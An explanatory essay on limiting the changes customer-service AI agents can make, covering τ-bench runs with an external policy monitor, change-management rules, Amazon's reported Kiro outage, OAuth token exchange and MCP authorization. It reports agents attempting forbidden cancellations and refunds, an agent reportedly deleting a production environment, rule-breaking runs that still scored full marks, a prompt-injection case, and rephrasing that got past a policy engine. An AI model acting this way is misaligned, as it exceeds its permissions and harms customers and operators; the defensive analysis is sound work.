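τ-bench leaves some rules to the model on purpose. The shop's tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the airline's booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. The travel agent that Tenable built had the same weakness in its price field. Palumbo and colleagues tested what happens when software outside the model enforces such rules.

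They translated the written policies of the airline and the shop into several dozen formal rules each, using Datalog, a database query language. Before each tool call runs, a program called a monitor checks the details of the call, the customer's earlier messages and the results of earlier lookups against the rules. For instance, it blocks a cancellation unless the ticket is in business class, the customer booked it within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or insurance covers the customer's reason. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

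The experiment used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four attempts at each of 164 tasks, both with and without the monitor. The agents had the written policy in both conditions. The averages for the three models were:

| | One attempt, no monitor | One attempt, monitor | All four attempts, no monitor | All four attempts, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
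| Shop | 86.3% | 87.4% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

GPT-5.2 gained the most, with its airline pass^4 rising from 34% to 62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower on the airline tasks with the monitor, but the monitor rarely blocked it there, so chance is a likely explanation. The checks added less than 7% to task time and less than 4% to task cost. Agents still completed 76% of the airline conversations in which the monitor blocked a forbidden call, and 82% of those in the shop.

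Blocked calls are a better measure than any score of how often agents attempt a wrong change. In conversations with customers who weren't trying to cheat, the monitor blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline conversations and 131 of 1,368 shop conversations, or roughly one in ten. The blocked calls included 42 cancellations that broke the airline's eligibility rules, 22 attempts to add bags nobody had requested, and 24 refunds to a destination the shop's policy didn't allow. Others would have done less harm, such as looking up a product before verifying the customer. Agents therefore attempted harmful changes in fewer than one in ten conversations, and newer models may do better.

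*Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites the first version of this work, titled *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, as raising compliance with policy from 48% to 93%, with no violations while the monitor was running. Palumbo and colleagues don't repeat these more dramatic percentages in the main results of the current version, so the figures in the table are safer to use.

"No violations" would mean only that the agent had not broken the rules as somebody had translated them from English for the monitor. If the translation leaves out a condition, the monitor will allow what the policy forbids. The monitor also depends on the facts it receives. It can look up whether a customer bought insurance, but it cannot verify her claim that she is cancelling because of illness.

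### What a full score can hide

An agent can pass a test by making the correct database changes in a way the rules forbid. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, giving the example of an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm it. The newer banking test has the same limitation. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses its tasks, the score depends on the final records and the facts told to the customer, and compliance with the verification rules is measured but doesn't affect the score.

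Palumbo and colleagues audited the 1,368 shop conversations that ran without the monitor. In 17 of them, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer, and 13 of those received full marks. In 11 cases, it changed an address after the policy had locked the order, and 9 of those received full marks. The audit also found two conversations with full marks in which the agent changed an address without first getting the customer's confirmation. These numbers are small and the lapses were mild, but the audit systematically covered only two rules.

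The omission matters more for account recovery. If the water-testing company's agent changes a recovery email, the new row looks the same whether the subscriber or a thief requested it. In a test where every simulated customer is genuine, an agent that skipped the identity check could get full marks, and so could a recovery tool with the fault Meta described. For the same reason, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports authorisation separately from success on τ-bench tasks.

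The answer key was sometimes wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks reports that 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or wording. In some, the key required the agent to cancel flights that the policy says it must not cancel, so an agent that followed the policy lost marks. Princeton now bases its main results on a set that excludes the faulty tasks. Sierra also corrected many tasks in March 2026, after audits by Amazon and others. Older airline scores are therefore poor evidence of small differences between models.

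The simulated customers are also unusually well informed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of business workflows, requires the simulated user to give only facts consistent with the task. Real customers confuse two orders or give last year's address. Dishonest customers are also hard to simulate. Pai and Xian used a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, as their fraudster because models with more safety training often refused to play the part. A real fraudster may be more inventive than a small model following a script.

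The original shop and airline had short policies, which made the task easier than it would be at many companies. τ-Banking partly corrects this, and other long-policy tests give similar results. On HANDBOOK.md, a test of following long corporate policies listed on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 52.3%. Surge AI sells training data to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that models still need it, but its figure is close to the best τ-Banking scores.

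τ-bench can also make agents look worse than they would in a real system. A careful operator would build the baggage and cancellation rules into the tools, which would prevent some of the mistakes that τ-bench counts against a model.

### Production logs and shadow runs

Operators can reasonably reply that they don't have to rely on invented customers. They can study logs of real conversations, and before launch they can do a *shadow run*, in which the agent receives real requests and proposes changes that the system records but doesn't carry out. Employees handle the requests as usual, and the operator compares their changes with the agent's. Both methods use the company's own policy and its real customers, including the confused and dishonest ones.

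There is little published evidence for either method. Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful* describes Sierra using "supervisor" agents to review the work of its other agents, and AI tools to pick out problematic conversations for people to read. It gives no error rates, and Sequoia is an investment firm writing about a founder. No operator seems to have published results from a shadow run that include the number of requests and wrong changes. Privacy makes such data harder to release, but not impossible. Sierra's μ-Bench, which Barres describes, contains 4,270 utterances from real customer calls, though it tests only whether software transcribes them correctly.

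Each method could also miss wrong changes. Logs show complaints and the changes that employees later reversed, but a customer may never complain about a wrong refund in their favour. In a shadow run, the customer answers only the employee's questions, so the operator doesn't learn how the customer would have answered the agent's. The comparison also treats the employee's decision as correct, so if a thief fools both the employee and the agent, the shadow run will record no error.

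## What does change-management practice require, and does it work?

No test has shown that an agent never makes wrong changes, so an operator has to decide which changes an agent may make on its own. IT departments have long faced the same decision about their staff, who also make mistakes and sometimes cheat. They handle it through *change management*, procedures that determine who may change a live system and what must happen first.

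### The steps from request to review

Suppose an engineer at the water-testing company wants to repair the chart that displays wrongly on phones. A traditional process has seven steps:

1. The engineer files a request that describes the change and the reason for it.
2. She assesses the impact, meaning which systems and customers the change could affect and how badly.
3. Someone with authority over the website approves or refuses the request.
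4. She tests the new code in staging.
5. The company schedules the release, avoiding the day when most subscribers receive their results.
6. She writes a *back-out plan*, the instructions for restoring the old chart if the new one fails.
7. After the release, she and her colleagues review whether it worked.

Many companies test the change and write the back-out plan before approval, so that the approver can see both. In large organisations the approver is often a *change advisory board*, a committee that meets regularly to consider requests from many teams.

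Few changes need all seven steps. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, sorts changes into three classes. A *standard change* is a routine, low-risk type of change that the organisation has assessed and approved once in advance, such as resetting an employee's forgotten password. Staff follow a documented procedure each time and need no new approval. A *normal change*, such as the chart repair, needs its own assessment and approval. An *emergency change* can't wait for the usual process, perhaps because attackers are already exploiting a flaw. It still needs approval, but from fewer people, and staff may finish the tests and paperwork afterwards.

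Emergency changes are dangerous because people skip checks under pressure. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports on a string of American outages in November 2026. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked failures at several large banks and the National Security Agency to botched security patches. AI models had been finding flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance accepts the disruption as a phase companies have to go through, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge before it collapses.

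That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that takes instructions from customers. Upset subscribers often call their requests urgent, and impostors have good reason to do the same. If calling a request urgent could move it into the emergency class, anyone could avoid the checks that way.

### NIST's rules on who may change a system

ITIL is voluntary, but US federal agencies must follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which many private companies also use. Its change-management control, described in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change of those types for its effects on security and privacy, and keep records of what it decided and did. Under Tarleton State University's version, *CM-3*, the owner of each information system chooses which types to control, and there must be a procedure for emergencies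 as well as for ordinary requests.

Under a second control, CM-5, organisations let "only qualified and authorized individuals" into a system to initiate changes, according to NIST's explanation, which is reproduced in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* describes a stricter option, dual authorization, in which two qualified people must approve and carry out any change to the most important parts of a system. Both are accountable for the change, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

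Dual authorization is a strong form of *separation of duties*, the principle that no one person should control a sensitive process from start to finish. For instance, an employee who adds a supplier to the payment system shouldn't also approve payments to that supplier. Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties* says the aim is to prevent any user from having everything needed to commit fraud alone.

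The duties may also lie in different systems, so under the current version of the control, according to Open Security Architecture, organisations should consider all their systems together. This matters for an agent with several tools. Suppose the water-testing company lets its agent change addresses in the subscriber database and order replacement kits in the warehouse system. Each permission looks harmless on its own, but a thief who persuades the agent to use both will receive free kits at an address he chooses.

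### Why a customer's request cannot be an approval

Change management lets almost anyone request a change but restricts who may approve one. When the subscriber writes "Refund $40", she is requesting a change, and an agent that treats her message as permission lets her approve her own refund.

She also lacks information that an approver needs, such as whether an employee has already refunded the order.

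The agent can't supply the missing approval either. It writes the tool call, so it would be approving its own work, based on a conversation that the customer partly controls. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the agent asked for confirmation before creating an account, but it asked the impostor. The Australian Signals Directorate's six-agency guidance says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when a change needs human approval.

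The approval therefore has to come from the operator. An employee can approve a request while it waits at an *approval gate*, which makes it a normal change. The operator can also approve a type of change in advance, along with its limits and back-out plan. Changes of that type are then standard changes, the only kind an agent should run on its own.

A subscriber decides where she wants her kit sent, and the agent should confirm the new address with her. But her confirmation shows only that the agent has understood her. The company still has to decide what proof of identity it needs to redirect a parcel and how late it will accept a new address.

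Another objection is that this stretches the rules beyond their purpose. NIST's control on change covers software, settings and operating procedures, while an address is data, and hardly any company has ever sent an address correction to a change advisory board. Companies didn't need to, because somebody had already reviewed the website form, and its code fixed which entry a subscriber could overwrite and in whose record. Submitting the form was in effect a standard change. An agent with a general editing tool, like the travel agent Tenable built, has no such limits until the operator writes them.

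A standard change also depends on each instance being much like the last, which is harder to guarantee with a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may take different actions even when the prompts appear identical. The operator should therefore base approval on what the tool will accept, which is fixed in code, rather than on how the model has usually behaved. The operator should reapprove the definition when the model or tool changes, because the first assessment no longer describes the system in use.

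### A standard change for the delivery address

The water-testing company might write its definition like this:

| Field | Definition |
|---|---|
| Change | Replace the delivery address in one subscriber's record |
| Who may ask | A subscriber who has logged in to the account that owns the record |
| What the tool can write | The delivery address only, never the name, email address, payment details or price |
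| Accepted values | One complete address that a postal lookup recognises, in a country the company ships to |
| Conditions | The warehouse has not picked the next order, and the subscriber has confirmed the full new address |
| Limits | One record per call, two changes per subscriber in 30 days, 500 changes a day in total |
| If a check fails | Change nothing and pass the request to a support employee |
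| Notice | Message to the email address already on file |
| Record | Old address, new address, time, conversation, and version of this definition |
| Back-out plan | Before dispatch, restore the old address. After dispatch, send another kit to the correct address |
| Owner | Head of customer operations, who approved the definition and answers for it |
| Review | Every six months, after any change of model or tool, or if more than 1 in 1,000 changes leads to a complaint |

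The numbers are illustrative, and a real company would take them from its own records. If subscribers normally make 150 address changes a day, a limit of 500 leaves room for busy days but stops an attacker who has found a way to redirect thousands of parcels. The operator's code must enforce every limit in the table, including the daily total across all conversations.

The back-out plan has two parts because the company can restore a row in a database but can't recall a parcel. Sending a second kit is a *compensating action*, which offsets a mistake without reversing it, and the company can afford the price of one kit. A back-out plan for the recovery email would be hard to write, because restoring the old address does nothing about the messages a thief has already read. Writing a definition for the chart repair would be even harder, because the next repair will involve different code with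 different effects.

### Do approvals by outside boards prevent failures?

Someone must approve requests that fall outside the standard changes, and traditional practice often gives that job to a board outside the team doing the work. The best-known evidence on such boards comes from DORA, a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys people who build and run software. It compares organisations on *lead time* (the time a finished change takes to reach production), *change fail rate* (the share of changes that cause a fault that needs repair), how often they release software, and how fast they restore service after a failure.

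The programme's founders published one set of results in the 2018 book *Accelerate*. According to the passage quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, organisations with outside approval did worse on lead time, release frequency and time to restore service. Their change fail rate was neither better nor worse, so the survey found no gain in safety to offset the delays.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that the 2019 research similarly found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. The data also supported an explanation of how boards could do harm. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which have more serious effects on production when something goes wrong. DORA adds that board members far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

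Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. But DORA's measure of performance includes speed, and waiting for a committee slows changes down, so part of the difference comes from the approval delay itself. The figure doesn't mean that these organisations had 2.6 times as many failures.

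All these results are correlations in what people reported about their own organisations. A bank running thirty-year-old software may have both a board and slow releases because the software is fragile. The causation may also run the other way, since DORA observes that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals. If so, boards could be preventing some failures without the survey showing it, because the organisations that set them up had more failures to begin with. Unlike a survey, an experiment that assigned boards to some teams at random could separate these possibilities.

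Forrester's *The New Change Management* supports a narrower conclusion. It found that effective change management was strongly correlated with system availability, but that sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, was not correlated with better availability or fewer failed changes. These findings are also correlational, and people whose systems rarely fail may be more inclined to call their process effective. Still, neither research programme found a benefit from sending all changes to a board, which is a good reason to have a class of standard changes.

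For changes that do need individual approval, DORA recommends peer review supported by automated tests. A colleague reads and approves the change during development, which satisfies separation of duties because the author doesn't approve her own work. The board still coordinates teams and settles large business trade-offs. DORA also advises organisations to identify high-risk changes early and review them more closely, since reviewers who have to treat every change alike have less attention for the ones that need it. Employees who have to approve an agent's every request will face the same approval fatigue.

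For customer-facing agents, this applies best to code changes. At Zapier, where an agent writes fixes in response to support tickets, the engineer who reviews each pull request is the kind of peer reviewer DORA recommends. It applies less well to refunds, because the main explanation for the harm done by approval boards is that changes pile up into large batches, and refunds aren't released in batches. Slow approval of a refund instead harms the customer, who has to wait longer for her $40.

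DORA's 2024 and 2025 reports both associated greater use of AI in development with less stable releases, although by 2025 greater use was also associated with faster delivery. A plausible reason for the instability is that AI helps people write changes faster than their tests and reviewers can handle. But these surveys cover developers who use AI tools at work, and they have the same weakness as DORA's earlier surveys.

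### Amazon's review rules after its outages

Amazon changed its review rules after failures in which AI tools played some part, though the company and the press disagree about how large. The change shows how a very large operator responded when it thought its checks had been too weak, although none of the failures involved a customer directing an agent.

The first failure occurred in December 2025. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from several anonymous employees. They said Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour outage followed.

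Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions given to a person or program). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon did not address whether Kiro had deleted anything, but said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

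The two accounts are compatible, because Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment and a misconfigured role could have allowed it to. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that is a reason to control the role, whoever or whatever uses it. The new peer-review rule does this by requiring a second person to review changes before they reach production.

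Amazon's shopping website and app had more failures in early March 2026. During one of them, more than 22,000 users reported problems, and some could not check out or see prices (Rogelberg, *‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026). The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note's list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Dave Treadwell, who runs Amazon's retail technology, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

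Amazon denied that as well, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a commentary by a longtime AWS watcher, was unimpressed by two such rebuttals in three weeks and said Amazon's communications had moved from "informing" to "coping".

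Another report, from NDTV, cites internal documents seen by Business Insider and describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. It required engineers working on those systems to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. If those rules applied to all changes to the 335 systems, whether or not anyone had used AI, Amazon could have tightened its reviews and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI. That is a guess, but it would reconcile most of what both sides said.

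By Amazon's account, human approval would not necessarily have prevented the March incident, because an engineer was already making the change and trusted the AI tool's advice. A second reviewer would have caught the error only by checking that advice against a source other than the wiki the tool had used. Amazon also admitted that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Limiting a change's reach, for instance by releasing it to a small share of users first, limits the damage even when every reviewer has been misled.

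DORA warns that adding approvals after an outage tends to slow releases and make matters worse, which would count against part of this response. But a temporary rule for the most important systems is far narrower than a board that reviews everything, and two reviews by fellow engineers may be close to what DORA recommends. Neither Amazon nor the press gave failure rates from before and after the new rules, so the episode can't show which view is right.

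### What governments ask of operators

Governments began issuing advice specifically about agents in 2026, and much of it resembles older change management. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choose safeguards to match. Under this guidance, an agent must have human approval before it carries out a high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. An agent's request to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed it.

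The guidance also suggests separating duties, but between agents, with roles such as an "Orchestrator", a "Reader" and an "Actuator" (the one that makes changes). It forbids agents to alter their own privileges. Several agents can jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, while high-stakes actions also need a human's approval. Approval by several agents is a weaker safeguard if they all run on the same model and read the same misleading conversation, because they may well make the same mistake. Two employees can also share a misconception, but either can check with someone else.

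The agencies also recommend giving an agent limited access at first, then widening that access as evidence accumulates or withdrawing it after failures. An operator could apply this to standard changes. The water-testing company might begin by letting the agent change only delivery addresses, then add refunds of up to $10 once the first few thousand address changes have gone well.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written a standard for agents used by government bodies. The standard accepts either a person who takes part in decisions ("human-in-the-loop") or one who supervises the agent and can step in ("human-on-the-loop"), and it asks for ways to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. It also requires the means to stop an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state. For a customer-service agent that makes thousands of small changes a day, supervision is the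 only realistic choice for most of them. A supervisor who notices a bad change will usually be too late to stop it and can only halt the next one, so most of the protection has to come from limits approved in advance.

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice to individuals, telling them to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve what they do. That works when the user owns what the agent is changing. If a subscriber reviews her refund before the company's agent issues it, she can catch a wrong amount, but her review doesn't protect the company from paying a refund she isn't owed.

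The five-country guidance has no rule for cases where a customer instructs the agent and the organisation bears the risk. Its support-ticket example does not involve customers. In a closer example, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security updates to apply one and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions let it delete the logs even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group.

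The same thing could happen at the water-testing company, with a subscriber in place of the insider and a refund in place of the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents the fewest privileges they need and checking identity and authorisation for each request. Those precautions are sensible, but they depend on someone having decided what a subscriber is entitled to once she has proved who she is. The guidance also doesn't define which actions on a customer's account are high-impact, so an operator can't use it to decide whether a $40 refund or a new recovery email counts. NIST's request for information about agents, published the same year, set no rules. For now, each operator has to work out these entitlements for itself.

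## Whose permissions should the agent use?

A database accepts changes from any program that presents a valid *credential*, such as a password or an access token, and the credential determines which records the program can change. Deciding what a subscriber is entitled to therefore doesn't by itself limit the agent. The water-testing company could give its agent a credential that covers every subscriber, one that has the same permissions as the subscriber in the chat, or one that works only for the current task.

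### One service account for every customer

A *service account* belongs to a program instead of a person. Giving the agent one is the quickest way to get it working:

1. The company creates an account that can edit any subscriber's record, and the operator's code stores its token.
2. A subscriber asks for a new delivery address.
3. The model returns a tool call with a customer number and the new address.
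4. The operator's code sends the change to the database with the agent's token.
5. The database confirms that the agent may edit subscriber records, and makes the change.

The database receives no information about who is in the chat, so it would accept a change to customer 5522's record just as it accepts one to customer 5521's. Unless an engineer has added a separate check, one subscriber's record is protected from another subscriber only as long as the model enters the right customer number.

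Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* describes a test of this arrangement on a finance system. An agent that answered employees' questions about pay had permission to read every salary in the company and change anyone's pay, although the employee using it could do neither. When the testers gave the agent its own identity, the system refused the same request from the same employee. Okta sells identity software and built the test itself, so the result shows that the mistake is possible but not how common it is.

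The name for this weakness, the confused deputy, dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which described an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

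The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers added the new permission. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to indicate which it was using. Blocking writes to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, while blocking writes to the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. The engineers tried letting the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

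Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no such reference to give the compiler.

An agent with a service account has the same problem. The customer supplies an identifier, such as an account number or email address, and the agent acts on it with the company's authority. The agent may be easier to misdirect than the compiler, because a language model reads the company's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text.

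### Authority borrowed from the customer

With *delegated authority*, the agent borrows permission from a verified customer and cannot exceed it. This requires the subscriber to have a *session*, the period after login during which the company's server recognises her browser. The address change then works like this:

1. The subscriber logs in and receives a token that identifies her as customer 5521.
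2. She asks the agent for a new address.
3. The operator's code sends her token and the agent's own token to an *authorization server*, a program that issues tokens.
4. The authorization server checks both and returns a new, short-lived token that names the subscriber and the agent.
5. The operator's code sends the address change with the new token.
6. The service that holds the subscriber records checks that customer 5521 may change this record and that this agent may change addresses.

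*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) is the internet standard that defines the exchange in steps three and four. The new token has a `sub` field for the subscriber and an `act` field for the agent. The standard also allows *impersonation*, in which the token identifies only the subscriber. Impersonation would still keep the agent out of other people's records, but the service could not give the agent less power than the subscriber has. The service's log would also show the subscriber changing her own recovery email when the agent had done it.

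In one of the standard's examples, the new token expires after 60 seconds. A short lifetime is useful because cancelling the subscriber's original token doesn't necessarily cancel tokens already obtained with it.

ServiceNow, whose default agent could once create administrators, now documents both arrangements. According to its *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent normally runs with the identity and roles of the person who invoked it. If the agent needs more privileges than that person has, an organisation can instead give it a fixed "AI user" account. Role masking, which restricts the roles available to an agent in the normal arrangement, does not apply to AI users, so it does not limit the agents given extra privileges.

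### Permission for one task

An agent limited to the customer's own permissions can still have too much authority. Suppose a subscriber pastes an email into the chat to show the agent her new address, and the email contains a prompt injection telling the agent to change her recovery email. She is allowed to change it, so an agent with all her permissions could make the change.

A single-purpose permission prevents this. The operator's code picks the task from a fixed list, such as "change delivery address". It then requests a token that names customer 5521 and the agent, works only at the address service, permits only address changes and expires within minutes. A stricter token would also permit only one specified new address and work only once.

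Jones and colleagues warn that such a token carries every requested permission at every requested service. If an operator wants the agent to read from the billing system and write to the subscriber database, but requests one token with "read" and "write" for both, the agent will also be able to write to the billing system. Requesting two separate tokens would avoid this.

Willing describes a simpler form of the mistake, in which an agent only needs to read a balance but has a token that can edit it. The agent in the PocketOS deletion also had a token with far broader permissions than its task required.

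### The intersection rule

An operator can combine these limits in one rule. The service allows action a on object o only if:

(a, o) ∈ C ∩ A ∩ T and p ≥ r(a)

C is the set of actions and objects this customer may use, A is the set this agent may use, and T is the set this task needs. The symbol ∩ means that a change must belong to all three. The customer has given identity proof at level p, and action a requires level r(a).

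Suppose customer 5521 logs in and asks to change their delivery address. The agent has permission to change addresses and issue small refunds for any subscriber, but not to change recovery emails.

| Attempted change | Customer may (C) | Agent may (A) | Task needs (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address of 5521 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Delivery address of 5522 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
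| $40 refund to 5521 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Recovery email of 5521 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |

The last part of the rule covers identity. The company might rank a password login as level 1, a login plus a code sent to a registered address as level 2, and a login plus a second factor such as a registered phone as level 3. If a refund needs level 2 and the subscriber has only logged in, the service prompts her for a code. Requiring extra proof of identity before a sensitive change is called *step-up authentication*.

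The task limit protects mainly against injected instructions and mistakes by the model. It does little against a dishonest customer, who can simply ask for a different task. The company has to rely instead on an accurate list of what that customer may do and a sufficient level of proof.

Some products for employees already use part of this rule. In an example from Workday, which sells personnel software, a user asks an agent to request the following Monday off, and the system allows only what both the user's permissions and the agent's permitted skills cover. In an example from Microsoft's documentation for agents in its business software, an agent has permission to read items but cannot do so because the user lacks that permission. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the user must always be able to do at least one thing that the agent cannot.

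Customers are harder to fit into the rule than employees, whose permissions are already recorded in the company's systems. A subscriber has no account in the billing system and has never been able to issue a refund, so the rule, read literally, would forbid every refund. The company first has to write down an entitlement, such as "a subscriber may receive up to $40 for her own kit if it arrived damaged". A refund service then holds the authority to move money and uses it only when a request meets the terms of the entitlement. The agent can request a refund from that service but never holds the billing credential.

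The service that owns the record should check permissions, because a check anywhere else protects only the requests that pass through it. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, makes this argument about agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. A rule that the Kubernetes server enforces still works if someone steals the agent's token and bypasses the other checks. The paper reports no measurements, but the argument doesn't depend on how often models misbehave.

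The service must also take the customer's identity from the session, never from the conversation. The water-testing company's original address tool took a customer number from the model. A safer version has no such field, and the server fills in the number from the subscriber's session. If customer 5521 writes "I'm customer 5522", the tool can change only her own address. A customer may have several orders, so a cancellation tool needs an order number from the model, and the service must check that the order is hers.

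The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Its guidance in *Tools* (2026) similarly calls a reference to a stored item, such as a shopping basket, "a name, not a capability", and tells servers to check the caller's authorization on every call.

### What OAuth and MCP can check

Token exchange is an extension of OAuth, a family of standards for giving a program limited access to an account without the owner's password. OAuth tokens can carry *scopes*, which are named permissions such as `files:write`.

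MCP's permission system builds on OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026, 28 July revision) makes authorization optional, so an operator can't assume that an MCP connection checks anyone's permissions. A web-based server that follows the specification must reject tokens meant for another server and must not pass them on. Someone who steals a token for the scheduling tool therefore can't use it with the billing tool.

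The program connecting to the server should request only the scopes it needs. If it later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server rejects the request and lists the missing scopes, and the program can ask for a new token. In MCP, this is called "step-up authorization". Unlike step-up authentication, it adds permissions and doesn't necessarily add proof of identity. The request for a new token also includes the scopes from earlier requests. An agent that changes an address and then issues a refund can end up with one token that covers both, so an operator that wants a separate token for each task has to set that up.

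Scopes are also usually too coarse to protect individual records. A scope called `address:write` would let the agent change addresses but wouldn't limit whose. The address service still has to check who owns the record and whether the warehouse has picked the order.

The standards also don't specify which agents may act for which people. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard from April, proposes a consistent way to name agents in tokens because existing systems name them in different ways, but it leaves the decision about who may act for whom to each deployment. That version of the draft expired on 1 November.

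MCP tools can also carry labels such as `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`, which don't restrict anything even though they look like permissions. A server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Programs must treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Even accurate labels would not distinguish the two most important cases at the water-testing company, changing a delivery address and changing a recovery email. Both tools overwrite one field in a database row, so an engineer would probably label them the same way. The labels are still useful for deciding when to show a confirmation message, which is their most common use.

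### Policy engines outside the model

A *policy engine* is a program that compares each proposed action with written rules and allows or refuses it. It can enforce limits that a scope can't express, such as a maximum refund. Palumbo and colleagues tested one such engine, a monitor, on τ-bench, and on average agents completed more tasks with it than without it.

Operators can also buy such engines. Mouzouni surveyed the documentation of four large agent platforms and found that AWS enforces rules written in the policy language Cedar outside the agent's code, where the agent cannot bypass them. MCP's maintainers suggest using tool labels as one input to such an engine, which could, for instance, block tools that contact the outside world once a session has read private data.

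*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine that intercepts an agent's tool calls and decides whether to allow them without consulting a language model. Permission comes from the operator's rules and from approvals recorded by the surrounding software, so a claim in the conversation that somebody has approved a change has no effect. The operator can also stop users from granting approvals, which suits a customer-facing agent because the user may be the attacker.

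AGATE also tracks where data came from, to stop an agent from sending private material to outsiders. This part was less successful, and the engine refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Rewriting the contents of a call could also get past the check. Both problems arise because the engine recognises data by matching text, so it can block an honest user who copies the text and miss an attacker who rephrases it. Checking that order 812 belongs to customer 5521 avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on matching text in this way.

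An ownership check depends on accurate records, though. Mouzouni built a prototype that uses labels listing the permitted roles to decide which company documents an employee's agent may read. In the first evaluation, the programs that fetched the documents attached the wrong labels, so a sales agent received personnel and finance material in most queries even though every permission check passed.

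With correct labels, neither the prototype nor a simple access filter leaked anything. The filter was also more useful. With it, the agent answered 116 of the 134 queries it was allowed to answer, compared with 105 with the prototype. The test used only eight invented documents and covered reading data, not changing it. But the same failure could occur at the water-testing company if an import error attached one subscriber's orders to another's account.

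### How Fin and Agentforce identify customers

Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells Fin, an agent that talks to customers through a chat window called the Messenger. Gray explains in *Authenticating users in the Messenger with JSON web tokens (JWTs)* that an unsecured Messenger accepts a claimed email address as identification. In the guide's example, an impostor gives Alice's email address, asks to transfer $1,000 to a new account, and succeeds.

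To prevent this, the operator's server creates a token containing the logged-in customer's ID and signs it with a secret key. An impostor who knows Alice's address can't produce the signature. From 31 January 2027, Intercom will require existing customers to use this method or an older form of verification, and the Messenger will treat unverified users as logged-out visitors.

Operators can add a second check before Fin uses a *data connector*, the link through which it reads or changes records in another system. According to Sher's *Secure Data connectors with One-Time Passcode*, Intercom emails the customer a six-digit code that lasts 10 minutes, and the customer has three attempts to enter it. Before running the connector, the system checks that the customer's email address hasn't changed since verification.

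Someone guessing at random has about a three-in-a-million chance of passing. A program that repeated the attempt in 10,000 conversations would have about a 3% chance of passing at least once, so the operator should also limit attempts per account.

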